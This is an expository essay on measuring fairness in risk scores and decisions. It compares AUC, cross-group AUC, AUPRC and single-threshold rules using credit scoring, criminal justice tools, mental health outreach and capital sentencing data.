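Suppose the scores of actual negatives in groups E and F follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores of actual positives also follow bell curves, with mean 1.683 and standard deviation 1 in E, and mean 2.661 and standard deviation 2 in F. For bell curves, AUC depends only on the gap between the means divided by the square root of the sum of the squared standard deviations. This ratio is 1.683/√2 in E and 2.661/√5 in F, both 1.19, so the AUC is 0.883 in both groups.

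| Cut-off | False positive rate, both groups | Recall in E | Recall in F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1% | 26% | 57% |
| 1.64 | 5% | 52% | 69% |
| 0.84 | 20% | 80% | 82% |
| 0 | 50% | 95% | 91% |

A lender that accepts 5% of future defaulters would approve 69% of the good applicants in F but only 52% of those in E. At a lenient cut-off, it would approve a larger share of good applicants in E, and the two differences cancel out in the average, so the groups' AUCs are equal. Balanced AUC therefore doesn't guarantee equal recall, meaning that the system finds deserving people equally often in both groups.

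AUC depends as much on false positives as on recall. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) expresses it as 1 minus the average false positive rate when the cut-off is set at each actual positive's score in turn. Someone worried about wrongful punishment could cite this formula to argue for balanced AUC.

Partial AUC covers only a chosen range of cut-offs, which brings the measure closer to actual decisions. For false positive rates up to 10%, average recall is about 48% in E and 67% in F, so partial AUC reflects the difference. But someone has to choose the range, so partial AUC loses some of the independence from cut-offs that made AUC attractive.

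### Equal AUC as evidence of neutrality

Northpointe defended COMPAS by citing similar AUCs. In 2020 the US Department of Justice made the same argument for PATTERN, a tool that estimates the risk of rearrest or return to custody after release from federal prison. The department called PATTERN "a neutral assessment tool" because its AUCs were nearly equal across racial groups. PATTERN's risk categories affect whether prisoners can earn credits toward earlier release.

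Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues (2023), in *The Misuse of AUC*, reject this inference. The cut-offs determine who counts as high risk, and the department has changed them repeatedly, in one version partly to reduce racial disparities. Changing them can move many people into a different category without affecting the AUC, so the AUC is not evidence that the categories treat racial groups equally.

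They also show that a higher AUC does not guarantee better decisions. In one of their examples, two classifiers each rank ten people, five of whom are actually positive. The first has an AUC of 0.88 but makes at least two mistakes at any cut-off. The second has an AUC of 0.84 but makes only one mistake at its best cut-off. If the two rankings came from different groups, the group with the lower AUC could get more accurate decisions.

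AUC also ignores whether scores are too high or too low. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues give the example of halving every score, which puts people into lower risk categories. Balanced AUC would still hold if only one group's scores were halved. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an online lender, found a similar problem. It reports that Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers who paid the same interest rate, and that the lender's risk score was miscalibrated in Black borrowers' favor. Comparing AUCs within each group does not test for this kind of error, because a score can rank Black borrowers correctly among themselves while understating the risk of all of them.

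Baker, Bosch and colleagues reply in *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* that many of these faults would affect any measure used alone. They object to judging AUC by the share of correct predictions, which can look high when a system misses most cases of a rare outcome. They would keep AUC for comparing models and add separate measures of bias. This is a good defense of AUC as a measure of ranking, but it does not support the department's use of it. Baker and colleagues agree that choosing a model by its AUC does little to stop it from working well for one group and badly for another.

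### Ranking people from different groups

Balanced AUC compares people only with others in their group, but applicants from every group usually compete for the same loans. A score could rank women correctly among women and men correctly among men, yet place many women who would repay below men who would default.

Kallus and Zhou measure this with xAUC, or cross-group AUC. For groups a and b, it is

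xAUC(a, b) = P(S₁ᵃ > S₀ᵇ),

where S₁ᵃ is the score of a random true positive from a and S₀ᵇ that of a random true negative from b. They then compare xAUC(a, b) with xAUC(b, a). If the first is higher, deserving members of a are more likely to outrank undeserving members of b than the other way round.

The first group of loan applicants and the second, a copy of it with every score lowered by 0.1, both have an AUC of 0.82, so they satisfy balanced AUC even though the second group is at a disadvantage. A good applicant from the first group outranks a defaulter from the second 89% of the time, but a good applicant from the second outranks a defaulter from the first only 75% of the time.

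Kallus and Zhou trained their own models on several public datasets. The table gives results for their logistic regressions, a standard type of statistical model. "Cross-group" means the chance that an actual positive from the named group outranks an actual negative from the other group.

| Data and positive label | Group | AUC | Cross-group AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS data, does not reoffend | Black | 0.737 | 0.604 |
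| | White | 0.701 | 0.813 |
| Framingham, develops heart disease | Men | 0.768 | 0.795 |
| | Women | 0.768 | 0.737 |
| German credit, repays | Under 25 | 0.726 | 0.708 |
| | 25 and over | 0.788 | 0.802 |

The COMPAS model is slightly better at ranking black defendants among themselves than at ranking white defendants among themselves. Yet it rates a white reoffender as riskier than a black non-reoffender only 60% of the time, while it rates a black reoffender as riskier than a white non-reoffender 81% of the time. The heart disease model satisfies balanced AUC exactly, but if places in a prevention program went to the people with the highest scores, women who were going to develop the disease would lose out to healthy men more often than men who were going to develop it would lose out to healthy women.

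An xAUC gap can also come from accurate scores. Groups A and B, with base rates of 50% and 20%, have calibrated scores and the same AUC of 0.883. A positive case from A outranks a negative case from B 96% of the time, while a positive case from B outranks a negative case from A 73% of the time. With the raw scores, both figures are 88%. Converting the raw scores into accurate probabilities created the gap, because B's lower base rate lowers the probability for everyone in B.

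Equal xAUC therefore tends to conflict with calibration when base rates differ, as equal error rates do. Kallus and Zhou acknowledge that calling an xAUC gap unfair assumes that people with the same outcome should face similar risks of misranking, whatever the base rates. They present xAUC mainly as a way to find possible problems and doubt that adjusting scores to equalize it is always appropriate. When they adjusted scores this way on the COMPAS data, the two xAUCs were 0.724 and 0.716, and the overall AUC fell from 0.743 to 0.730.

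Later work often includes comparisons across groups. *FairPOT* (2025) adjusts scores to trade off overall AUC against the xAUC gap. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) requires the AUC within each group and between each pair of groups to be close to the overall AUC. This requirement is stricter than the balanced AUC in the guides, and the calibrated scores of A and B would fail it unless the allowed margin were wide.

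### The precision-recall alternative

When positives are rare, a model can have a high AUC even though many of its positive predictions are wrong, as with the lender whose AUC stayed at 0.82 while its precision fell to 19%. Some researchers therefore prefer the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which *Fairness Interventions in Classification* (Souverain and Égré, 2024) defines as the area under a plot of precision against recall. Barr and colleagues recommend comparing groups by AUPRC instead of AUC when a dataset has unequal numbers of positive and negative outcomes.

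AUPRC is a poor measure for comparing how well a score ranks people in groups with different base rates. Groups A and B have the same AUC, so the score separates positives from negatives equally well in both, but their AUPRCs are about 0.88 and 0.70. The whole difference comes from B's lower base rate. A random score would have an AUPRC of about 0.50 in A and 0.20 in B. Barr and colleagues direct users to score-based measures partly to avoid the effect of unequal base rates, but AUPRC reintroduces that effect.

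McDermott and colleagues identify another problem, which arises when developers use AUPRC for the whole population to choose between models. AUPRC gives more weight to mistakes among people with high scores. Suppose a lender's six applicants, ranked from highest to lowest score, would default, repay, repay, default, default and repay. Swapping either the top two or the bottom two corrects one mistake and raises the AUC from 0.44 to 0.56. But the top swap raises the AUPRC, calculated as the average of the precision at each applicant who would repay, from 0.56 to 0.72, while the bottom swap raises it only to 0.59.

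People from a group with a higher base rate tend to have higher scores, so correcting ranking mistakes within that group tends to raise AUPRC more. McDermott and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for two groups. If the scores are calibrated for the group with the lower base rate, then as that rate approaches zero, the correction that raises AUPRC most almost certainly involves two people from the other group.

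In simulations with base rates of 5% and 1%, improving the model step by step to raise AUPRC favored the group with the higher base rate, and in the more realistic version the other group's AUC fell. Raising AUC instead improved ranking in both groups. On four real datasets, results were mixed where base rates were close, but AUPRC favored the higher-rate group more as the gap in base rates grew (a rank correlation of 0.905). The theorem covers only extreme gaps, so the size of the effect in an ordinary lending dataset remains uncertain.

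McDermott and colleagues recommend AUC when missed positives are especially harmful or when several groups must share scarce resources fairly. They reserve AUPRC for cases where false positives are much worse than missed positives and fairness between groups is not a concern, such as choosing molecules for expensive drug trials. Their advice supports the guides' suggestion to choose models by AUC when recall matters, but it does not show that groups with equal AUCs will have equal recall.

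### How well credit scores rank different borrowers

Credit scores show why people might want balanced AUC. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied VantageScore 3.0, a widely used US credit score, among people who applied for mortgages between 2009 and 2016. They defined default as being at least 90 days late on a payment for another loan or credit card within two years, which let them include applicants who were refused a mortgage. They estimated race and ethnicity from names and addresses and used a credit bureau's estimates of income.

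| Applicants | AUC |
|---|---|
| Non-minority | 0.863 |
| Minority | 0.805 |
| Higher income | 0.868 |
| Lowest quarter by income | 0.787 |

With such a gap, if the scores followed bell curves with equal spread, a lender that approved 20% of future defaulters from each group would approve about 76% of non-minority applicants who would repay, and 65% of such minority applicants.

The gap may have arisen because developers fit one model to everyone, or because the law bars them from using race. To test these explanations, Blattner and Nelson built their own models from the credit records of 364,979 applicants. With XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, the AUC gap between non-minority and minority applicants was 0.047. The gap was 0.048 when they trained a separate model for each group, and 0.046 when they gave the groups equal weight in training.

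Differences in the credit records themselves accounted for more of the AUC gaps, between 46% and 53%. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts on file, compared with 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. They were also about twice as likely to have a serious past default, which also made the score less accurate.

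Most of the remaining gap was among people with no past defaults, and adding data on payday loans did not narrow it. Blattner and Nelson suggest that less stable incomes may make a first default harder to predict for minority and low-income borrowers. If so, better credit files would not fully equalize the AUCs. Still, using a model of the mortgage market, they estimate that equally precise credit scores could cut disparities in approval rates by up to half.

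More recent work also connects poor data with unequal accuracy. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that incomplete credit histories can make predictions less certain for some groups, so a lender that flags uncertain cases may flag those groups more often. In health data, *Local Discrimination of Binary Classifiers via Localized AUC Functional* (2026) compares two subgroups of 1,775 people with median AUCs of about 0.9 and 0.7. The subgroup with the lower AUC was poorer and 27% Black, compared with 14% in the other.

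Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, are more optimistic about better models. Their machine-learning model predicted default more accurately than a widely used credit score for young, low-income and minority borrowers, mainly because it handled poor data better. Blattner and Nelson's results are compatible with this. In their test data, switching from VantageScore to XGBoost raised the AUC from 0.774 to 0.840 for minority applicants and from 0.829 to 0.887 for others. XGBoost therefore ranked minority applicants more accurately than VantageScore had ranked other applicants, although the gap between the groups narrowed only from 0.055 to 0.047.

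Both scores would fail a strict test of balanced AUC, and the result would barely reflect this improvement in the second score. A lender could pass the test by adding random noise to non-minority applicants' scores until their AUC fell to 0.840.

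## The view that priorities belong in the cut-off

Sam Corbett-Davies, Sharad Goel and their co-authors would estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply the same cut-off to everyone, based on the relative harm of false positives and false negatives. A lender can equalize AUC across groups by adding noise to one group's scores, which helps no one. Corbett-Davies and his co-authors find a similar problem with requiring equal precision or equal error rates.

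### From the harm of errors to a cut-off

Long's formula for the cut-off, C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN), comes from comparing two expected harms. C_FP and C_FN are the harms of a false positive and a false negative, and r is a person's chance of having the positive label.

1. A positive decision is wrong with probability 1 − r, so its expected harm is (1 − r) × C_FP.
2. A negative decision is wrong with probability r, so its expected harm is r × C_FN.
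3. The positive decision is at least as good when (1 − r) × C_FP ≤ r × C_FN.
4. Rearranging gives r ≥ C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN).

If a false positive is ten times as bad as a false negative, the cut-off is 10/11, or about 0.91. For someone with a 90% risk, the expected harm is 0.1 × 10 = 1 for a positive decision and 0.9 for a negative one, so the decision should be negative. At a 92% risk, the expected harms are 0.8 and 0.92, so the decision should be positive. If a false negative is ten times as bad, the cut-off falls to 1/11, or about 0.09. Prioritizing precision therefore raises the cut-off, and prioritizing recall lowers it.

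Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, apply this reasoning to pretrial detention. Every detention does harm, but it prevents a crime only if the person would have committed one. The cut-off is the harm of a detention divided by the benefit of preventing a crime. If the benefit is twice the harm, courts should detain people whose risk of committing a crime is at least 50%.

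A single cut-off minimizes expected harm when errors do the same harm to everyone and the risk estimates are accurate. Any other policy makes a negative decision about someone above the cut-off or a positive one about someone below it, and both increase expected harm. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues prove that a single cut-off is also best when the number of detentions is fixed. If the law requires equal false positive rates, the best policy normally uses a different cut-off for each group.

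With accurate estimates, the cut-off also guarantees a minimum precision. If the cut-off is 10/11, everyone who receives a positive decision has at least a 10/11 chance of having the positive label, so precision will be at least about 91% in every group, apart from chance variation. The cut-off does not guarantee a minimum recall, so anyone who wants one in every group has to require it separately. For example, with a cut-off of 1/11, a group whose members all had an 8% risk would receive no positive decisions, and its recall would be zero.

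### Why rates differ under one cut-off

Applying one cut-off to everyone does not produce equal precision or equal error rates. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. The margin is the cut-off, where a small difference in risk changes the decision. Precision is the average risk of everyone above the cut-off, including people far above it. Recall and the false positive rate also depend on how risk is spread across the whole group. With the same 50% cut-off, precision was 80% in group A and 73% in group B, and the false positive rates were 20% and 5%.

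Diabetes screening is a real example. In an expanded version of the 2018 paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) consider a proposal to screen every adult with at least a 1.5% risk of diabetes. By the formula, this cut-off treats a missed case as about 66 times as bad as a needless test. They used survey data on about 15,000 US adults to estimate risk from age, body mass index and race. Diabetes was more common among Asian Americans (11%) than White Americans (9%). The 1.5% cut-off would screen 79% of Asian Americans without diabetes and 67% of White Americans without it.

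Doctors could instead screen 75% of each group by using a cut-off of 2.2% for Asian Americans and 1% for White Americans. They would then skip an Asian patient with a 2% risk but test a White patient with a 1.1% risk. Equalizing false positive rates would also lead doctors to skip some patients at higher risk than others they test. The 2023 paper proves that, for almost every set of risk distributions, the policy that minimizes expected harm has neither equal selection rates nor equal false positive rates across groups.

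These rates also don't show which cut-off a group faces. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a group's false positive rate may be higher because its cut-off is lower or because its base rate is higher. The rate can also fall without anyone being treated better. Suppose a court detains 100 of the 500 black defendants who would not commit a violent crime, a false positive rate of 20%. If police then arrest another 500 low-risk black people for minor drug offenses and the court releases them all, the false positive rate falls to 10%, although the court still detains the same 100 people.

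In their 2017 paper, Corbett-Davies and colleagues measured the effect of a single cut-off on 3,377 defendants from Broward County, using their own model of violent reoffending. If the court detained the riskiest 30%, it would detain 32% of the black defendants who did not go on to reoffend violently and 14% of the white defendants who did not. If it equalized these rates while still detaining 30% of defendants, 14% of those detained would be people the single cut-off would have released. The researchers estimate that violent crime by released defendants would rise by 7%.

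Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that equalizing false positive rates harms both groups. If the best cut-off is 25%, equalizing the rates requires cut-offs of about 31% for black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (Their text swaps these two figures, but it also says that white defendants face the stricter standard.) Some white defendants then lose their freedom needlessly. Black communities lose some protection from crime if most violence occurs within communities, as the argument assumes.

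### High precision is not equal precision

Fear of convicting innocent people is a reason to want high precision, but the guides' rule wrongly treats it as a reason to want equal precision across groups.

Suppose a court convicts 100 people from each of two groups, G and H. Everyone convicted in G has a 99% chance of being guilty. In H, 50 people have a 99% chance and 50 have a 91% chance. All 200 people are above the 10/11 cut-off, but precision is 99% in G and 95% in H, so the court fails predictive parity.

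The court could pass the test by convicting another 20 people from G, each with a 75% chance of being guilty. On average, 114 of the 120 people convicted in G would then be guilty, so precision would be 95% in both groups. Five more innocent people in G would go to prison, and the five innocent people already convicted in H would gain nothing. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a mistaken acquittal, the court would be doing harm worth 50 mistaken acquittals to prevent 15.

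Alternatively, the court could raise H's precision to 99% by acquitting the 50 people with a 91% chance of being guilty. That would spare four or five innocent people and free about 45 guilty ones. Someone who thinks this is worthwhile wants a cut-off above 10/11 and has the same reason to use that cut-off for G.

The same gap exists for recall. A screening program that finds 95% of sick people in one group and 85% in another fails equal opportunity, while a program that finds 85% in both groups passes, even though it misses more sick people.

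Defenders of parity can reply that equality matters in itself. A convicted person from H is five times as likely to be innocent as one from G, and people in H might reasonably resent that even if precision is high in both groups. But this argument is about how to distribute errors. It would apply equally if recall had priority, so it doesn't support choosing the fairness measure according to whether precision or recall matters more.

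People who care about groups can also ask for something other than equality, such as extra weight for the worse-off group or a minimum level for every group (Wilms and Heitz, 2026, *Fairness vs Performance*). Extra weight for the worse-off group still favors precision of 99% for G and 95% for H over 95% for both, because G gains and H loses nothing. Both results meet a minimum of 95%. Someone whose main worry is wrongful conviction is better served by a minimum precision in every group than by predictive parity.

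### What a single cut-off takes for granted

The formula gives everyone the same cut-off only if errors do the same harm to everyone. In the 2017 paper's example, detaining a defendant who is the only person caring for her children does more harm than detaining someone without children. If needless detention is 20 times as bad as a mistaken release, instead of ten times, the cut-off rises from 91% to 95%. Corbett-Davies and Goel, like Long, accept that such differences could justify separate cut-offs for different groups. They also make an exception for decisions that affect other people, such as admissions at a university that wants a diverse class. Cut-offs based on harm would equalize precision or error rates only by coincidence, so these exceptions do not support parity.

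A more serious difficulty is that the risk estimates may be wrong. Suppose two defendants each have a 40% chance of committing a crime, but police catch 75% of offenders in one defendant's neighborhood and 25% in the other's. A model trained on arrests would estimate their risks at 30% and 10%, and a court with a 25% cut-off would detain only the first. Biased arrest records also distort parity measures. Corbett-Davies and Goel call errors in the recorded outcome "perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning". They suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, where the racial makeup of people arrested is close to what victims report.

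Risk estimates can also be wrong because a model leaves out group membership. In Broward County, among people with a COMPAS score of 7, fewer than 50% of women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. In the diabetes data, when the model omits race, a nominal 1.5% cut-off corresponds to an actual risk of about 1% for White patients and 3% for Asian patients. Treating equal risks equally may therefore require using sex or race to estimate risk, which can raise legal objections.

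Calibration alone does not make the estimates good enough. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) show that calibrated scores can sometimes produce equal error rates at one common cut-off. This is possible for groups A and B if the 500 highest-risk people in A receive a score of 0.80 and the rest 0.20, while the 320 highest-risk people in B receive 0.50 and the rest 0.06. These scores are calibrated, and a cut-off of 0.50 produces recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups. But a score of 0.50 in B covers people whose chances range from 20% to almost 100%. Applying one cut-off to these scores has the same effect as applying cut-offs of 50% in A and 20% in B to the original estimates.

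Critics can also argue that a gap in error rates may mean the model is worse for one group, which was part of Hardt and colleagues' case for equal error rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that the false positive rate is a poor test of this. Their Broward County model had a much higher false positive rate for black defendants than for white defendants, but its AUC was nearly the same for both groups (0.76 and 0.75). They then deliberately made the predictions for black defendants worse by giving low-risk and high-risk people the same average score. The false positive rates became equal only when the AUC for black defendants had fallen to 0.57, little better than guessing.

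This shows that a gap is weak evidence of a worse model. But a single cut-off does not protect people from poor estimates, as with the lender who looked only at addresses.

The cause of a gap seems to affect whether people consider it unfair. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to rate imaginary cancer prediction systems. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate and one trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants rated three combined systems, with accuracy of 88% for both races, 83% for both, or 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B. Participants preferred equal accuracy when the separate models were equally accurate or when they had no information about those models. When the separate models differed, participants tended to see keeping the difference as fairer.

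The study is less clear about unequal data. According to its introduction, participants were less willing to accept gaps when they blamed imbalanced data, but according to its abstract, they favored keeping differences especially when these matched data imbalances. The participants may not represent the public, because the researchers recruited them through a university engineering department, student housing and data science groups.

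### Mental health outreach in Johnson County

Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental health care to people at risk of returning to jail. For *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) built models to select 500 people for outreach over four months. They chose among the models by precision, the share of those 500 who went back to jail within a year. Their fairness goal was equal recall across racial groups, because people who need help should have the same chance of being offered it whatever their race.

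When the number of places is fixed, a model with higher precision for the whole population also has higher recall. Suppose 1,000 people will return to jail and there are 500 places. If 250 of the people selected are among those 1,000, precision is 50% and recall is 25%. If 300 are, precision is 60% and recall is 30%. The guides' question about which matters more therefore cannot affect the choice of model here, and the fairness measure needs a separate justification.

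With one cut-off for everyone, recall was about 50% higher for white people than for non-white people. The researchers used earlier data to find separate cut-offs that equalized recall while keeping the total at 500, and tested them on later data. Across all the models, precision fell by an average of 0.06 percentage points. In a further test over several periods, the chosen models' recall was 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people before separate cut-offs made it nearly equal. Results varied more for Hispanic people, who made up only about 11% of the population studied. In three other projects, on housing inspections, school dropout and school fundraising, closing large recall gaps changed precision by no more than one percentage point.

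These results are compatible with the proof that a single cut-off is best. The proof shows that separate cut-offs do worse if the estimates are accurate, but not that they do much worse. People just below the cut-off in one group have almost the same risk as people just above it in the other. Replacing 30 people who have a 48% risk with 30 who have a 46% risk loses 0.6 of a correct selection on average, which lowers precision among 500 people by 0.12 percentage points. Some people with slightly higher risk still lose their places because of their race, which supporters of a single cut-off object to.

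Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the loss was small because the program had few places, so its cut-off fell where many people on both sides would return to jail. They expect larger losses in larger programs, or where a model is much less accurate for one group. This may partly explain the larger loss in Broward County, where the court would detain 30% of defendants, whereas the Johnson County program selected 500 people from roughly 8,000. The two studies also equalized different rates.

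Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach*, report on a field trial in the county. They chose a model by its precision among the 100 people it scored as highest risk, because the outreach team could contact 100 people a month. In the last year of historical data, 82 of those 100 returned to jail, 4.8 times the overall rate. The model ranked people of different races about equally well among the highest scores, but ranked Black people less well further down. An auditor who compared recall only among the people selected would have missed that weakness.

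From May 2019 to January 2020, the researchers randomly assigned people to an outreach group or a control group. Each month the team received 100 names from the outreach group, without knowing their risk levels. Forty came from those with the highest scores, 40 from the middle fifth and 20 from the bottom two-fifths. The sample sizes in the paper's table add up to 1,523 people, but the text gives a total of 3,221, which is too many for nine months of lists. The table below gives the results for the highest-risk people over the following year.

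| Outcome | Control group | Estimated effect of outreach | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the county's mental health services | 16% | +10.8 points | 0.002 |
| Arrested in the two largest cities | 24% | −6.0 points | 0.10 |
| Booked into jail | 51% | −3.7 points | 0.41 |
| Days in jail | 44.1 | −11.8 days | 0.08 |

Only the increase in service use was statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. Effects on arrests and jail were small and inconsistent among people with lower scores. The COVID-19 pandemic also disrupted the trial. Monthly jail bookings fell by about 40%, and the team replaced home visits with letters.

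The trial tested an assumption behind ranking people by risk, that those at the highest risk gain the most from being selected. The researchers had suspected that these people's needs might be too great for outreach to help, but the results give some support to putting them first. The trial did not test separate cut-offs for each race, which Rodolfa and colleagues planned to add before regular use, so the evidence that recall can be equalized with almost no loss of precision comes from historical records. In those records, need is measured by whether a person returned to jail. If police arrest one group more readily, people with the same mental health needs may still have unequal chances of getting help, even when recall is equal for people who return to jail.

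## Capital sentencing: can equal precision be checked, and is it enough?

Barr and colleagues recommend calibration and predictive parity for death sentences because precision matters most there. Following this advice requires finding out how often the predictions behind death sentences are right, and whether that rate is the same for each group.

In the United States, every death sentence depends on a prediction that the defendant is guilty, which is the prediction the guides refer to. In some states, it also depends on a prediction that the defendant will be violent again. The evidence on both predictions is about decisions by juries, judges and expert witnesses, not algorithms. Fairness measures still apply because they only compare predictions with outcomes.

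### How many people sentenced to death are innocent

A lender eventually learns which of its borrowers default, so it can calculate its precision. Courts have no equivalent record of who was guilty. A court would not convict a defendant it knew was innocent, and most convictions receive little review afterwards.

Death sentences are an exception because lawyers and judges reexamine them repeatedly. Death sentences make up less than 0.1% of US prison sentences but accounted for about 12% of known exonerations from 1989 to early 2012. In *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*, Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014) used this extra scrutiny to estimate how many people sentenced to death are innocent.

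Among 7,482 people sentenced to death between 1973 and 2004, 117 (1.6%) were exonerated, but this understates the number of innocent people for two reasons. Some had been on death row for only a year or two, while exonerations take about ten years on average. Also, 36% had left death row to serve prison sentences instead, and people who no longer faced execution were exonerated at about one-eighth the rate of those who still did.

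To correct for this, the researchers used survival analysis, a method used in medical studies when some patients leave early. It estimates the chance of exoneration in each period among people who still face execution, then combines the periods. For example, if the chance is 1% in each of two periods, the combined chance is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or about 2%, however many people leave death row for other reasons in between. The combined chance over 21.4 years was 4.1% (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 5.2%).

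This figure estimates the false discovery rate, so precision would be about 96%. It depends on three assumptions:

- **People who left death row were as likely to be innocent as those who stayed.** This is probably wrong in both directions. Officials try hard to avoid executing innocent people, so those executed were probably less likely to be innocent. Courts also reduce sentences when they have doubts, so people resentenced to prison were probably more likely to be innocent. If no one executed would have been exonerated, and people resentenced to prison would have been exonerated at 1.77 times the average rate, the estimate is still 4.1%.
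- **Everyone exonerated was innocent.** If 10% of them were guilty, the estimate falls to 3.7%.
- **Every innocent person who faces execution for 21.4 years is exonerated.** If some are not, the true share is higher.

Gross and colleagues consider 4.1% a conservative estimate. Whether it is conservative depends partly on how often courts reduce sentences because of doubts about guilt, and much of the evidence on that is anecdotal.

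The estimate covers all defendants together, so it cannot show whether precision is equal across races. Even separate estimates for each race would be too imprecise to show much. If the 7,482 people were split into two equal groups, a gap of less than about 2.4 percentage points in the estimated share of innocent people could easily be due to chance. The comparison could therefore miss a real difference, such as 3% innocent in one group and 5% in the other.

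High precision in death sentences also does not protect everyone who is wrongly convicted. Interviews with jurors show that lingering doubt about guilt is the strongest available predictor of a life sentence rather than a death sentence. Gross and colleagues infer that innocent people make up a larger share of convicted capital defendants who are spared death than of those sentenced to it. Sparing them makes death sentences more precise but leaves them in prison for life with much less chance of exoneration.

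### Two figures from the same exonerations

The National Registry of Exonerations, an archive of known US exonerations since 1989, allows comparisons by race. *Race and Wrongful Convictions in the United States 2022* (Gross, Possley and colleagues, 2022) analyzes the registry's 1,167 murder exonerations. Of the people exonerated, 55% were Black and 32% were white.

**A Black person convicted of murder is about 80% more likely to be innocent than others convicted of it.** Black people make up 40% of prisoners serving time for murder but 55% of those exonerated. The ratio of Black people to others is therefore about 1.8 times as high among the exonerated (55/45) as among prisoners (40/60). This figure compares false discovery rates, so it is evidence about predictive parity.

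**An innocent Black person is about 7.5 times as likely as an innocent white person to be convicted of murder.** Black people make up 13.6% of the US population and white people 59.3%. Nearly everyone is innocent of murder, so each group's population approximates its number of innocent people. Dividing 55/13.6 by 32/59.3 gives 7.5. This is a ratio of false positive rates, which equalized odds requires to be the same across groups.

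The 80% figure compares Black people with everyone else, while the 7.5 figure compares them only with white people. According to the report, Black people are also more than seven times as likely as white people to be in prison for murder. If innocent Black people are 7.5 times as likely as innocent white people to be convicted, then a convicted Black person is at most about 7% more likely to be innocent than a convicted white person (7.5/7 = 1.07).

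On these figures, most of the 80% gap comes from Hispanic people and other groups, who make up 14% of those exonerated but about a third of prisoners serving time for murder. Prisoners from these groups may be innocent less often, or their wrongful convictions may be less likely to be discovered. Predictive parity would nearly hold between Black and white people, even though innocent Black people face a much higher risk of conviction. Hellman's parole figures showed the same contrast between the share of punished people who are innocent and the share of innocent people who are punished.

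The ratio of 7.5 reflects everything that leads to a conviction, not just the jury's decision. Gross, Possley and colleagues attribute much of the disparity to high murder rates in Black communities, which bring more innocent Black people under suspicion. They also report known police misconduct in 58% of Black exonerees' cases and 38% of white exonerees' cases. The ratio for innocent people who reach trial could be quite different, but nobody records how many acquitted defendants were innocent. Equalized odds at trial is therefore at least as hard to check as predictive parity.

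Both figures also rest on the assumption that innocent people of every race are equally likely to be exonerated. Black people exonerated of murder had waited about 16 years on average, compared with 13 for white people, so more innocent Black people may still be waiting. The figures come from comparing decades of exonerations with the prison population on a single date, and the report describes them as estimates or illustrations.

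The victim's race seems to matter too. About 13% of murders by Black people have white victims, but 26% of Black people exonerated of murder had been convicted of killing someone white.

### Using reversals to test precision

In *A Test of Racial Bias in Capital Sentencing*, Alesina and La Ferrara (2014) used reversed death sentences to look for racial bias. Many more death sentences are reversed on appeal than end in exoneration, so reversals provide enough cases to compare.

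Their method is an outcome test, which judges decisions by how they turn out. They assume that a trial court imposes death when the evidence passes a threshold. If the court uses a lower threshold when the victim is white, more of the death sentences in those cases should be mistakes. The test treats a death sentence as a positive prediction and a reversal as a sign that the prediction was wrong, so equal reversal rates mean predictive parity.

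They compare cases by the victim's race, separately for white and minority defendants. Comparing white and minority defendants directly could be misleading, because the evidence may differ between them, for example if minority defendants have worse lawyers. Error rates could then differ even under a single threshold, a problem called infra-marginality.

The data cover death sentences reviewed between 1973 and 1995. State courts automatically review every death sentence on direct appeal, and some cases later reach federal courts in what is called habeas corpus review. Alesina and La Ferrara's working paper gives these reversal rates for about 3,700 direct appeals and 500 federal cases:

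| Review and defendant | White victim | Minority victim |
|---|---|---|
| Direct appeal, white defendant | 37.3% | 39.5% |
| Direct appeal, minority defendant | 37.7% | 34.7% |
| Federal review, white defendant | 35.8% | 47.1% |
| Federal review, minority defendant | 37.5% | 28.4% |

Minority defendants' death sentences were more likely to be reversed if the victim was white, by 3 percentage points on direct appeal and 9 in federal review. White defendants' sentences were less likely to be reversed if the victim was white, but that difference was not statistically significant. If courts were harsher whenever the victim was white, reversals should have been more common in white-victim cases for both groups of defendants. Alesina and La Ferrara conclude that the bias was against minority defendants accused of killing white people.

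Comparing cases only by the defendant's race would have missed this pattern. When the rows are combined, the reversal rate on direct appeal is about 37% for both white and minority defendants. In federal review, it is about 37% for white defendants and 35% for minority defendants. Predictive parity nearly holds between the two groups, but it fails among minority defendants when their cases are separated by the victim's race.

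The statistical evidence is weak for the country as a whole. The p-values for minority defendants are 0.10 and 0.08 from one-sided tests, which look for a difference in only one direction. Two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values. The evidence is stronger for federal review of Southern cases, where the reversal rates were 38.7% with white victims and 23.2% with minority victims (p = 0.01). On direct appeal in the South, the gap was about 3 points and not significant.

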